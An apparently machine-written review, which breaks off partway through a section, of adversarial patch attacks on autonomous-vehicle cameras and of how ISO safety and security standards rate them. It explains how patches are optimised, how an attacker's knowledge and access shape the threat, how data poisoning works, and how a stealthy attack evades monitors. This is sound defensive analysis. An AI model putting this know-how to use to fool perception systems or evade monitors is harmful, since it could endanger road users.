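# Adversarial patches in autonomous driving: how severe the threats are and which defences fit them

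## Adversarial patches and what an attacker needs to use one

An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually a printed sticker or poster, that makes a computer-vision model misread the scene around it. The patch is usually in plain view, and a person who notices it sees an odd sticker, but it can cause a model that labels objects in camera images, such as stop signs or pedestrians, to miss a real object or detect one that does not exist. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems steer and brake partly on the output of such models, so a patch beside the road could be a safety problem. Researchers have spent most of a decade trying to find out how serious that problem is.

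Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced adversarial patches in *Adversarial Patch*, in an experiment that did not involve driving. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and an image classifier (a model that gives one label to a whole picture) labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Pasting a picture of a real toaster into test images was far less effective. They argued that because a classifier must give each image one label, it learns to detect the most salient item, and an optimised pattern can be more salient to it than any real object.

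### From one camera frame to the brakes

Labelling an image is only one of several steps in how a vehicle uses it. When a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, its camera outputs a frame, which is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. From this frame, an object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A tracker matches the boxes from frame to frame, so the sign persists as one object even if the detector occasionally misses it. The planner uses the tracked objects to compute a path and a speed, in this case a stop at the line, and the controller converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car slows, the camera captures the sign from slightly closer, and the process repeats.

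*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, points out that each module in this chain relies on the output of the module before it. An error at the camera can therefore affect the brakes, though it can also disappear before reaching them.

Patches attack several camera tasks besides detection. Sign recognition works out what a sign means, such as whether the speed limit is 30 or 80. Segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or person. Lane detection finds the markings that a lane-keeping system steers by, and depth estimation computes distances, sometimes from a single image. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a patch disguised as dirt on the road surface that shifted the detected lane to the left, so the car steered left. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*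 (2025) reports patches that caused depth errors of up to 6 metres, with a success rate of 93%.

Some driving systems use a single network, rather than separate modules, to turn camera images into driving commands. Shen, Wang and colleagues could still dismiss these designs as demonstrations in *SoK* (2022), an earlier review of 53 papers. That judgement is dated now that researchers study patches against driving systems that use large vision-language models, as in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026).

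### The arithmetic of a patch

Written as a formula, a patch replaces part of an image:

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, and M is a mask, a grid that holds 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the pattern replaces the original image only where M is 1. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula with different letters.

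The older kind of attack, the pixel perturbation, changes an image x to x' = x + δ, where no entry of δ may exceed a small limit ε. The attacker may change every pixel, but each only slightly, say by a few hundredths of the brightness range. In a patch attack, the attacker may change only the pixels inside a mask, but may give them any colour. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a patch 200 pixels square covers about 2% of the image. Brown and colleagues concluded that a model hardened against small changes everywhere may still fail against a large change in one place.

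Attackers also have a practical reason to make patches visible. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) notes that in the physical world they often have to do so to be sure that the camera captures the pattern.

A pattern tuned to one photograph tends to stop working once the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had dealt with this a few months before the toaster sticker, by a method they named expectation over transformation. The idea is to optimise the average result over many simulated viewing conditions, and not the result on one image. In the version that Brown and colleagues adapted for patches, the attacker looks for

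p* = argmax over p of E[ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ], with x from X, l from L and t from T

This is easiest to read from the inside out.

- A(p, x, l, t) is the image x after the attacker has transformed the patch p by t (a rotation, say, or a change of size) and pasted it in at location l. It is the mask formula again, with l and t settling where M equals 1.
- P(y* | …) is the probability that the model gives to y*, the label the attacker wants. The logarithm makes a view in which the patch fails outright count heavily against it.
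- E is the average over random draws: images from a collection X, locations from a range L, transformations from a range T.
- "argmax over p" picks the pattern with the highest average.

An attacker who only wants the right answer to disappear minimises the probability of the correct label instead.

The method's success depends heavily on which transformations T includes. Brown and colleagues used shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Athalye and colleagues also simulated changes of lighting, camera noise and printer colour errors, and applied the method to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. In the same test, a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 photographs. They also found that a pattern generally has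 to change the object more if it must work in a wider range of conditions. Their objective included a penalty for looking different from the original object. Brown and colleagues made that penalty optional and added the average over backgrounds, so that one pattern would work in scenes its designer had never seen.

For a driving attack, T has to describe the view from an approaching car. Each time the distance halves, a sign fills about four times as many pixels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that earlier stop-sign attacks sampled sign sizes in proportions that did not match what a moving car films, and named this as one of two reasons why those attacks had so little effect on the vehicle.

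Attacking detectors also required a different method. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would find a toaster where the toaster patch was and detect everything else as normal. Sharma and colleagues confirm that patches built for classifiers usually fail against detectors, because a detector proposes many candidate boxes per frame and there is no single label for the patch to change. Later designers got round this by optimising patches against the box positions and labels together.

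### What the attacker knows

The danger of a patch depends on three things that are easy to confuse: what the attacker knows, what the attacker can touch, and what goes wrong when the attack works. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats an attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals as separate parts of its taxonomy. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues), a taxonomy from the firm neurocat and Volkswagen, does the same.

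A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and trained weights, and can therefore calculate how to change each pixel of the patch to push the output the desired way. A grey-box attacker has only part of this knowledge. In the grey-box attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, the attacker did not have the weights but in many cases could read the model's confidence scores. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. Assion and colleagues divide black-box attackers by the feedback they receive: the probabilities for every label, the final label only, answers to a limited number of queries, or nothing.

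An attacker with no feedback can still build a patch on their own models and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four classifiers and found that it also fooled a fifth. But to fool an unseen model reliably, the patch had to be much larger than an attack made for one known model and one known image. It fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

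Surveys classify transfer attacks differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) calls these attacks "grey-box", while Shen and colleagues count them as black-box. Shen and colleagues found that two thirds of published attacks on driving systems assumed white-box knowledge and about 9% were black-box.

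An attacker can get much of the white-box knowledge they want without going near the victim's car. Assion and colleagues observe that anybody can film traffic to collect images like those the model was trained on. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who obtains and studies a camera of the same model as the target's.

### What the attacker can touch

Shen and colleagues divide attacks into those that change the driving environment, those that feed a sensor false measurements, and those that need internal access to the system. For a camera, it helps to treat the light's path to the lens as a separate category, which gives four places where an attacker can interfere: the object, the space between the object and the camera, the camera itself, and the image data inside the vehicle. Attacks on the image data are no longer physical.

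An attacker can change the scene by placing a patch on an object in it. The standard example is a sticker on a stop sign, and another is the dirt-like patch on the road surface. Once the patch is in place, the attacker can leave.

In the space between object and camera, the attacker changes the light. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment with a round mirror that threw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the classifier then read as 80. *SwitchPatch* (2025) lists projectors and laser beams among the other tools. Such an attack leaves nothing behind on the sign, but somebody has to supply the light while the target drives past. (Surveys disagree about projectors: Shen and colleagues file them with stickers, since the pattern ends up on the object.)

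An attacker who tampers with the camera targets one particular vehicle. Shen and colleagues cite a translucent film with coloured spots that, when stuck to the lens, made a detector miss vehicles and stop signs. The attacker needs physical access to the car, but the film then stays on the lens wherever the car goes.

An attacker with write access to the image data can alter pixel values after the camera has produced them, for instance with malware on the driving computer. Pixel perturbations suit this kind of access because they require exact pixel values, which an attacker cannot set with a printed pattern that the camera sees through weather and a lens. Only about 11% of the attacks in the review by Shen and colleagues relied on compromised software or on tampering with the model's training.

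A single attack can need two of these at once. The patch of Zhu and colleagues sits at the roadside and does nothing to most passing cars. It takes effect when a sound signal disturbs the motion sensors of one car's camera and blurs the image in a particular way. The attacker can therefore choose a victim, but needs a second piece of equipment that can also fail.

### What goes wrong

Zhu and colleagues also define three types of attack by the attacker's goal. A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object, a creating attack makes it detect an object that is not there, and an altering attack makes it mislabel an object, as with the speed sign under the mirror.

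Attacks on lanes and depth fit this scheme badly because they change a measurement rather than making an object vanish, appear or change its label. Khan and colleagues have a category for attacks that shift an object's bounding box away from its true position, and Assion and colleagues describe a variant in which pedestrians shrink in the model's output, so they seem farther away than they are.

Hiding an object is not always the most harmful of these goals, because the harm also depends on the driving situation. Hiding a stop sign at an empty junction may have no consequences. A phantom stop sign on a fast road can cause emergency braking and a rear-end collision, the scenario Zhu and colleagues use to motivate their work. Shen and colleagues add a less dramatic case, in which a car is stuck behind an obstacle that does not exist and blocks traffic.

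All these goals describe a model-level failure, a wrong output from one model. A system-level failure is unsafe behaviour by the whole vehicle, such as running the stop line or leaving the lane. An attack can often cause the first without causing the second. Wang and colleagues tested published stop-sign attacks on a real road, measured how often detectors missed the altered signs at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign 71% of the time, averaged over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres. But none of the attacks they tested made the simulated car run the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds.

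Measurements by Wang and colleagues explain the 71%. The detector saw nothing beyond 20 metres even with an ordinary sign, and averaging its miss rates in the same way gives 66% with no attack. It did detect the attacked sign at distances where the car still had to decide whether to stop. Under another attack, a better detector missed the sign in just under 10% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 20 frames per second it films about seven frames between those two distances. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven would be less than one in ten million. The tracker also retains earlier detections.

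This result applies to particular attacks and does not show that patches are harmless. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the rest of the pipeline, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a patch that produced a sustained steering deviation, and argues for judging attacks by what the vehicle does over time rather than by accuracy on single frames.

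### Why the strongest attacker may not be the greatest risk

In theory, the most powerful attacker has white-box knowledge and write access to the image data. This attacker knows each frame exactly, does not need to average over lighting and viewpoints, and can make changes that nobody will see.

But someone who can rewrite camera frames has already broken into the driving computer, and from there it may well be simpler to interfere with the messages between modules, another attack that Shen and colleagues list. Fooling the vision model then adds little to the harm the intruder could already do. A sticker is a much weaker attack and may fail in rain or at the wrong angle, but it needs no break-in and acts on every passing car whose model is susceptible to it. Brown and colleagues noted in 2017 that one person could design a patch and put it online for others to print.

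Risk combines the severity of the harm with the feasibility of the attack, both of which have formal scales, and feasibility strongly favours attacks from the roadside. Guesmi and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker controls the surroundings than the sensors or the data pipeline. Khan and colleagues conclude that physical-world attacks are more accessible and scalable. However, their evidence is the pattern of published research, not a record of criminal attacks.

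This ordering does not hold in every case. A sticker can affect any car that passes it, which is also a weakness, since Zhu and colleagues point out that a test car with a patch detector could find it before the intended victim arrives. And if a single intrusion could spread to a whole fleet through a manufacturer's software updates, an attacker who broke into the computer could reach more cars than one who used a sticker.

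## How risk assessments rate patch attacks

Carmakers have two standard procedures for rating dangers. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, contains a hazard analysis for accidental harm. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, contains a threat analysis for harm that an attacker intends, and UN vehicle-approval rules require such an analysis. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues draw this distinction in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025). A patch attack has elements of both, since an attacker intends it but the result is the kind of crash that safety engineers already analyse.

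### Severity, exposure and controllability

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could malfunction, such as failing to detect a stop sign, and the driving situations in which each malfunction could hurt somebody. They then rate each combination on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains in plain terms:

- Severity is the harm the event could cause, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
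- Exposure is how often a vehicle is in that driving situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability is the ability of an average driver, in a fit condition and with ordinary training, to avoid the harm. The classes run from C0 (controllable in general) to C3, the worst.

Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. Level D is for the highest risk and has the strictest safety requirements, according to *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024).

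Exposure is a poor measure for patch attacks because it describes how often a situation comes up in ordinary traffic. A rare situation lowers the final level, but an attacker can seek one out, for example by putting the patch on the one stop sign in town that stands just past a blind bend.

Controllability depends on who is driving. On the industry's six-level SAE automation scale, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives the worst controllability class, C3, to the hazard that a crafted input makes a model misread the scene, because from Level 4 upwards there is no driver to fall back on. The same sticker can therefore get a stricter rating for a robotaxi than for a car whose driver is watching the road. Benyahya and colleagues note that an operator, on board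 or remote, may still bring an attacked Level 4 vehicle to a safe stop. But that takes time, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers the last 15 metres before a stop line in just over a second.

It is also unclear whether this analysis should cover patches, because no component has broken when a detector misses a patched sign. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 does not mention neural networks, and that another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, including those caused by the shortcomings of sensors and machine learning.

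### Impact, feasibility and risk

Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, set out the steps of a threat analysis. The analyst names an asset, the damage that could follow from compromising it, the threat that could cause this damage, and the attack paths an attacker could use to carry out the threat. For a patch on a stop sign, the asset could be the detector's list of objects, the damage could be a collision at the junction, and the threat could be the loss of the sign from that list. The attack path would be designing, printing and attaching the patch.

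Analysts rate the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They derive the safety rating from the severity classes of ISO 26262. In the standard's example, which Marques and colleagues reproduce, a car's headlamps go out at night and it hits a tree at medium speed. This crash is in severity class S3, so analysts rate its safety impact as severe. Headlamps stuck on low beam have a moderate operational impact.

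Each attack path also receives a feasibility rating from very low to high. A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard offers this matrix as an example, and a manufacturer may use another.

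Several attack paths often lead to the same damage. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains that the standard then suggests using the highest feasibility rating among them, so the easiest path sets the risk. Breier and Hou also formally define one path as dominating another if it can cause at least the same damage and demands no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment, which means the dominated path cannot raise the risk.

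Breier and Hou devised this comparison for attacks on vehicle hardware, but it also applies to an intruder in the driving computer. If sending the planner a false list of objects is no harder than rewriting camera frames and can do the same damage, it dominates the pixel perturbation, but not a roadside patch, which requires no break-in.

### A worked rating of a roadside patch

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the method for rating attack feasibility open, but an annex gives three examples. The most detailed method adds up points for five factors. More points mean the attack takes more effort, so a high total means low feasibility. The table shows the point values that Breier and Hou list and the resulting scores for two versions of a patch on a stop sign. The patch scores are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment.

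| Factor | Points | Patch that needs confidential model data | Patch built from public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 |
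| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 18 (medium) | 11 (high) |

Both versions assume that an expert needs up to a month to design the patch and can produce it with ordinary equipment. The window of opportunity is rated easy because the sign stands in a public place and the attacker needs only a short time beside it. The versions differ only in what the attacker must know. A white-box attacker needs the manufacturer's confidential model, while an attacker who relies on transfer can work with public models. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 4 for the white-box patch and 5 for the transfer patch.

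The lower total assumes that the transferred patch works. None of the five factors covers the chance that an attack fails, so a patch that fools the target on one approach in ten scores the same as one that fools it every time.

Small differences in judgement also change these ratings. An analyst who considers the window moderate rather than easy, perhaps because passers-by might notice somebody at the sign, adds three points to each total, which lowers the ratings to low (21) and medium (14). Elapsed time has a larger effect. If the design takes six weeks instead of four, the points for time rise from 4 to 17, and the totals become 31 (very low) and 24 (low).

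*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes a different point table, from an earlier vehicle security project called EVITA. That table assigns 10 points, not 17, for anything that takes up to six months. Under it, the patch developed in six weeks from public knowledge would total 17 points and fall in the middle band.

Designing a patch takes far more effort than using one. Breier and Hou observe that smart-card evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Someone who downloads a finished pattern and prints it needs less than a day, no expertise and no knowledge of the model, which comes to 1 point if the window of opportunity is easy. Publishing one working patch could therefore immediately raise the feasibility of attacks on a confidential model from medium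 to high, with no change to the car.

### The same patch rated by access alone

The simplest of the three example methods rates feasibility only by the attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the target. Feasibility is high for attacks over a network, medium for attacks from an adjacent network, low for those that need local access, and very low for those that need physical access. If an analyst classifies the roadside patch as a physical attack, its feasibility is very low whatever it costs to make, and a severe impact then gives a risk value of 2, compared with 4 or 5 under the five-factor method.

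The remaining method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V is the value for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs, and U for any action the victim must take. Breier and Hou show that physical attacks cannot get a high score with this method either. V is 0.20 for physical access, and the other three values multiply to at most 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556. E therefore cannot exceed 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 is rated very low.

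But "physical" may be the wrong label for a roadside patch. Breier and Hou mean access to the vehicle's hardware, for example to connect a tool to a control unit. A sticker on a sign acts on the car's camera from many metres away, without touching the car. Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that the method gives an attack a higher rating the greater the logical and physical distance from which it works. By that reasoning, an analyst could treat the patch as an adjacent attack, which gives medium feasibility and a risk of 4. None of the labels really fits, because the method was designed with data connections in mind and the patch uses light.

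The bias against physical attacks makes some sense for car theft, where a thief must open up one car at a time, but little for patches, because one patch can affect many cars. Of the three methods, the five-factor one suits patches best because it can at least distinguish a cheap sticker from an attack that requires stolen model weights.

### Published ratings of patches and poisoned data

Pavlitska and colleagues combined the hazard and threat analyses into one procedure and applied it to the camera system of a vehicle at SAE Level 3 or 4. They rated the risk as high for all three threats that concern a model's lack of robustness.

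The first threat is a crafted object that an attacker places in the scene. The assessors rated its feasibility as medium because the attacker needs physical access, and they assigned robust training and detection as treatments. The second is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. They rated its impact as high because a crash could follow, and its feasibility as medium because the attacker must get physically close. The treatments are physical robustness and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images. The third is poisoned data, where the attacker uploads manipulated images into the training set so that the model misbehaves in particular contexts. They considered this easy and rated its feasibility as high, with monitoring of the dataset's integrity as the treatment.

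The medium rating for objects and stickers matches the 18-point version of the worked example, but it cannot be converted to a number from 1 to 5 because Pavlitska and colleagues used low, medium and high instead of the standard's scales.

They account for detection unevenly. For a different threat, an object with an unrealistic shape, they reduced the feasibility to low because a monitor could detect it, and so rated the risk medium. They did not do the same for the sticker or the crafted object, although they recommend detection as one of the treatments for crafted objects. An analyst who applied the same reduction to both might well rate all of these threats as medium.

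The high feasibility of poisoning is also open to doubt. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured such an attack on a small network that recognises German street signs. The network's accuracy fell from 94% to 6%, and the attack took about 17 minutes of computing on a desktop machine. But they had poisoned half of the training images. An outsider who adds images to a public dataset is unlikely to control that much of a carmaker's data, and poisoning fewer images would presumably do less damage. The experiment did not test how an attacker would get access to the data, which would be harder than the computing.

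Grosse and Alahi (2024) cover a much wider range of attacks in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*. They reviewed over 170 papers on attacks against AI components, including adversarial examples, hidden backdoors, privacy breaches and the copying of models, and introduced qualitative measures of each attack's exposure and severity. Pavlitska and colleagues note that this work is not a complete threat analysis. Grosse and Alahi mainly conclude that security evaluations need to be more realistic, and they list transfer, tests of whole systems, attacks during training and effective defences among the areas that need more research. An analyst needs evidence on the first two to rate a patch, since transfer affects the attack's feasibility and whole-system behaviour affects its impact.

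### Which attack would somebody choose?

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) reviews 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against vehicle perception and sorts the attacks into eight categories. It defines risk as the likelihood that somebody will use a given type of attack in real life. This definition is closer to attack feasibility than to risk in the sense of ISO/SAE 21434, because it leaves out the harm an attack would cause.

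They named seven factors that could influence an attacker's choice: the knowledge required, effectiveness, robustness to weather and lighting, deployability, stealthiness, cost, and how realistically researchers had tested the attack. They scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost. They rated each of these 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is the most attractive to an attacker, and multiplied the three values to get the score.

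| Attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage sticker over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
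| Acoustic signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The printed image ranked first because anyone with a printer can make one, put it up quickly and pass it off as an advertisement. It is an ordinary picture rather than an adversarial patch, such as a poster of a person that a camera-based model classifies as a pedestrian. Patches are just as cheap and easy to place, but their noise-like patterns look more suspicious. Camouflage looks just as suspicious as patches and takes more work because it must cover the entire object.

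At the other end of the scale, one laser attack shares the lowest score. Its equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and stands in full view of the street. *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), a companion policy brief, still calls the attack "very dangerous". The two ratings are consistent because the score measures how tempting an attack is, not how much harm it does.

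The scores work as a rough ranking but not as probabilities. Chakraborty and Chen justify multiplying the factors by treating them as independent, but independence alone does not make the likelihood of an attack equal to the product of three separate likelihoods. A score of 1 also does not mean that somebody is certain to put up a deceptive poster.

Small changes to the scoring would also change some places in the ranking. If a 3D object's cost were rated medium instead of high, its score would double to 0.67 and tie with the patch. If a patch needed white-box knowledge and this counted as a further factor of 1/3, the patch's score would fall to 0.22, while the ordinary printed picture, which needs no knowledge of the model, would stay at 1. The ranking therefore supports defending against printed pictures more strongly than it supports putting patches second.

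### What severity means in each scheme

The schemes use similar words for different quantities.

| Scheme | Severity or its counterpart | Other factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Injury to people | Exposure, controllability | ASIL A to D |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Safety, financial, operational and privacy damage to road users | Feasibility | Risk 1 to 5 |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Consequence for the drive, such as a crash or a late response | Feasibility | Low to high risk |
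| Grosse and Alahi | Severity of attacks on AI components | Exposure | Qualitative assessment |
| Chakraborty and Chen | None | Deployability, stealthiness, cost | Score up to 1 |
| Schröder and Breier | Loss of model accuracy | Steps, time and computing resources | Four separate values |

Schröder and Breier measure a failure of the sign classifier, a fall from 94% to 6%. This does not show what a car would do with the classifier's output, so it cannot replace an injury scale. The two ISO standards, by contrast, use scales that begin with harm to people, so the analyst must first decide whether a wrong label would lead to any. An analyst who looked only at the miss rates that Wang and colleagues measured would probably have rated the impact as severe, although the simulated car still stopped.

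None of the main scales accounts for the number of victims. A patch that could kill one person gets the same top rating, S3, as one that could cause a crash every day until somebody removes it. The older EVITA scale did better. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, its safety ratings ran from 0 to 4, and the top rating covered life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles.

They also used EVITA to rate two ways of manipulating a system that sends speed limits to cars by radio. They gave false notices of a lower limit a safety severity of 2 and judged that drivers could cope fairly well. They gave raising the limit a 3, with poor controllability, because it could severely injure several road users, including pedestrians. The same reasoning would apply to a patch that makes a sign for 30 read as 80.

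Risk assessments disagree most about how much the need to be near the road limits an attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues treat physical proximity as a moderate obstacle, while Chakraborty and Chen give patches the best possible score for deployability because an attacker only has to stick one up. Under the attack-vector method, the need for proximity can reduce the feasibility rating to the lowest level. The evidence favours Chakraborty and Chen on placement, since walking up to a sign requires no special access. But their score leaves out the work of designing an effective patch, which may well justify the medium rating from Pavlitska and colleagues.

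### Attacks that a monitor would notice

The standard method can give the same risk value to an attack that sets off an alarm and to a more dangerous one that passes unnoticed. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) demonstrates this with attacks on a car's internal network, not with patches. In a simulated lane-keeping system, it compares a stealthy attack, which fed the controller slightly false position data, with cruder ones that blocked the data or replaced it with random, repeated or frozen values.

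All five attacks pushed the car out of its lane and took little effort, so each was rated as severe and highly feasible and received the maximum risk score of 5. No monitor flagged more than 2.4% of the samples during the stealthy attack, but the best monitor for each of the cruder attacks flagged between 66% and 100%.

ud din and Ahmed therefore added a term for detection. The standard offers a formula as an alternative to the matrix, R = 1 + I · F, where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility. Their version is

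R_det = 1 + I · F · E, with E = 1 − (the alarm rate of the best monitor)

E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. For a severe impact and high feasibility, I · F is 4. The stealthy attack has an E of about 0.98, so its risk stays at 4.91. The frozen-value attack has an E of 0.34, so its risk drops to 1 + 4 × 0.34, or about 2.35. The risk from blocking the data drops to 1.

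The five factors do not account for the detection of either patches or false network data. In principle, an analyst could calculate E from a patch detector's alarm rate, but the formula treats an alarm as if it prevented the harm. A car that flags a suspicious pattern ten metres from a stop line at 30 miles per hour has less than a second to act, and it must also identify what the patch is hiding. A useful E for patches would count only alarms that come early enough for the car to respond safely.

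It also differs from the stealthiness that Chakraborty and Chen score, which includes whether people nearby would notice the setup. A garish sticker may be obvious to a pedestrian and still go undetected by the car's software.

### How far the ratings depend on judgement

Nearly all of these numbers are expert estimates. Pavlitska and colleagues state that their ratings reflect their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts to check them. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say a user study is needed to obtain real ones.

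After their first months of applying ISO/SAE 21434 at a parts supplier, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) also reported, in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, that it was difficult to rate feasibility realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner's team singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. In the worked example, changing that factor by one step was enough to change both ratings.

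Hazard analysis has the same weakness. Benyahya and colleagues cite a workshop by Khastgir and colleagues where the participants' experience and cultural biases influenced the results. Using a database instead of judgement does not settle the rating either. Marques and colleagues took their inputs from a public catalogue of attack patterns and rated the risk of a Bluetooth attack at 3, while the standard's own example puts it at 4. They suggest that their value may be more realistic, but they had no record of real attacks to check it against.

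Another option is to add factors to the assessment. Benyahya and colleagues describe a threat analysis that Ghosh and colleagues built for perception systems, with one factor for the robustness of the AI and another for mitigation. This addresses the missing question of whether an attack works, but it makes the calculation more complicated.

Breier and Hou instead propose that analysts give no credit for resistance that nobody has documented or tested, because rating an attack as infeasible amounts to claiming that the system resists it. Under their rule, knowledge of the item counts as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from another unit of the same type. They wrote the rule for hardware attacks, but it would suit patches equally well. A manufacturer that wanted the seven points for a confidential model would have to show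 that attackers could not extract the model from a car they had bought, and that patches built on other models fail against its own.

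## Experiments that compare digital and printed patches

A feasibility rating assumes that an attack works once somebody carries it out. This assumption is risky for patches because researchers often test them only by pasting the pattern into stored images, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes of many earlier studies. A patch that succeeds in such a test may fail when it is printed, placed beside a road and filmed by a moving camera.

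### Why physically deployable patches form a class of their own

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, Rossolini (2025) argues that printed patches threaten vehicles differently from pixel perturbations, partly because they need no access to the image data. Patches also get past intrusion detection software, which looks for signs of a break-in, because the camera is only filming what is in front of it.

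The thesis adds that an attacker who can already write pixels does not need a subtle perturbation. They could fill the frame with invalid values, which later calculations cannot use, or change the pixels without limit. Keeping every change below a small ε takes a lot of computing and gains the attacker little unless a person is checking the images.

This reasoning depends on the application. Rossolini excludes social networks from it. Unlike cars, they let anyone upload an image, so an attacker can perturb pixels without breaking into the system.

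Pixel perturbations are still useful for testing safety. Suppose an engineer can prove, for an image x and a model f, that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε

If a model is guaranteed to be robust to perturbations up to a limit ε, no disturbance within that limit can change its output, whether it comes from an attacker, a noisy sensor or image compression. Rossolini therefore considers such perturbations more useful for understanding and improving safety than as a concrete security threat. The guarantee does not cover patches, because their changes exceed ε. Patches are also useful for safety because they can represent the worst unexpected object a car might meet.

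All of this concerns access. It makes printed patches the more plausible attack on a car, but it does not show that they work.

### Photographs, a simulator and a poster in the street

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches in three increasingly realistic settings. They attacked segmentation networks and gave the attacker white-box knowledge. Their main score was the mean intersection over union. For each class, it compares P, the pixels that the network assigns to the class, with G, the pixels that really belong to it:

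IoU = (pixels in both P and G) / (pixels in P or G or both)

A perfect result has a mean of 1 over all classes. Without a patch, the three networks fast enough for real-time use scored between 0.69 and 0.78 on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs.

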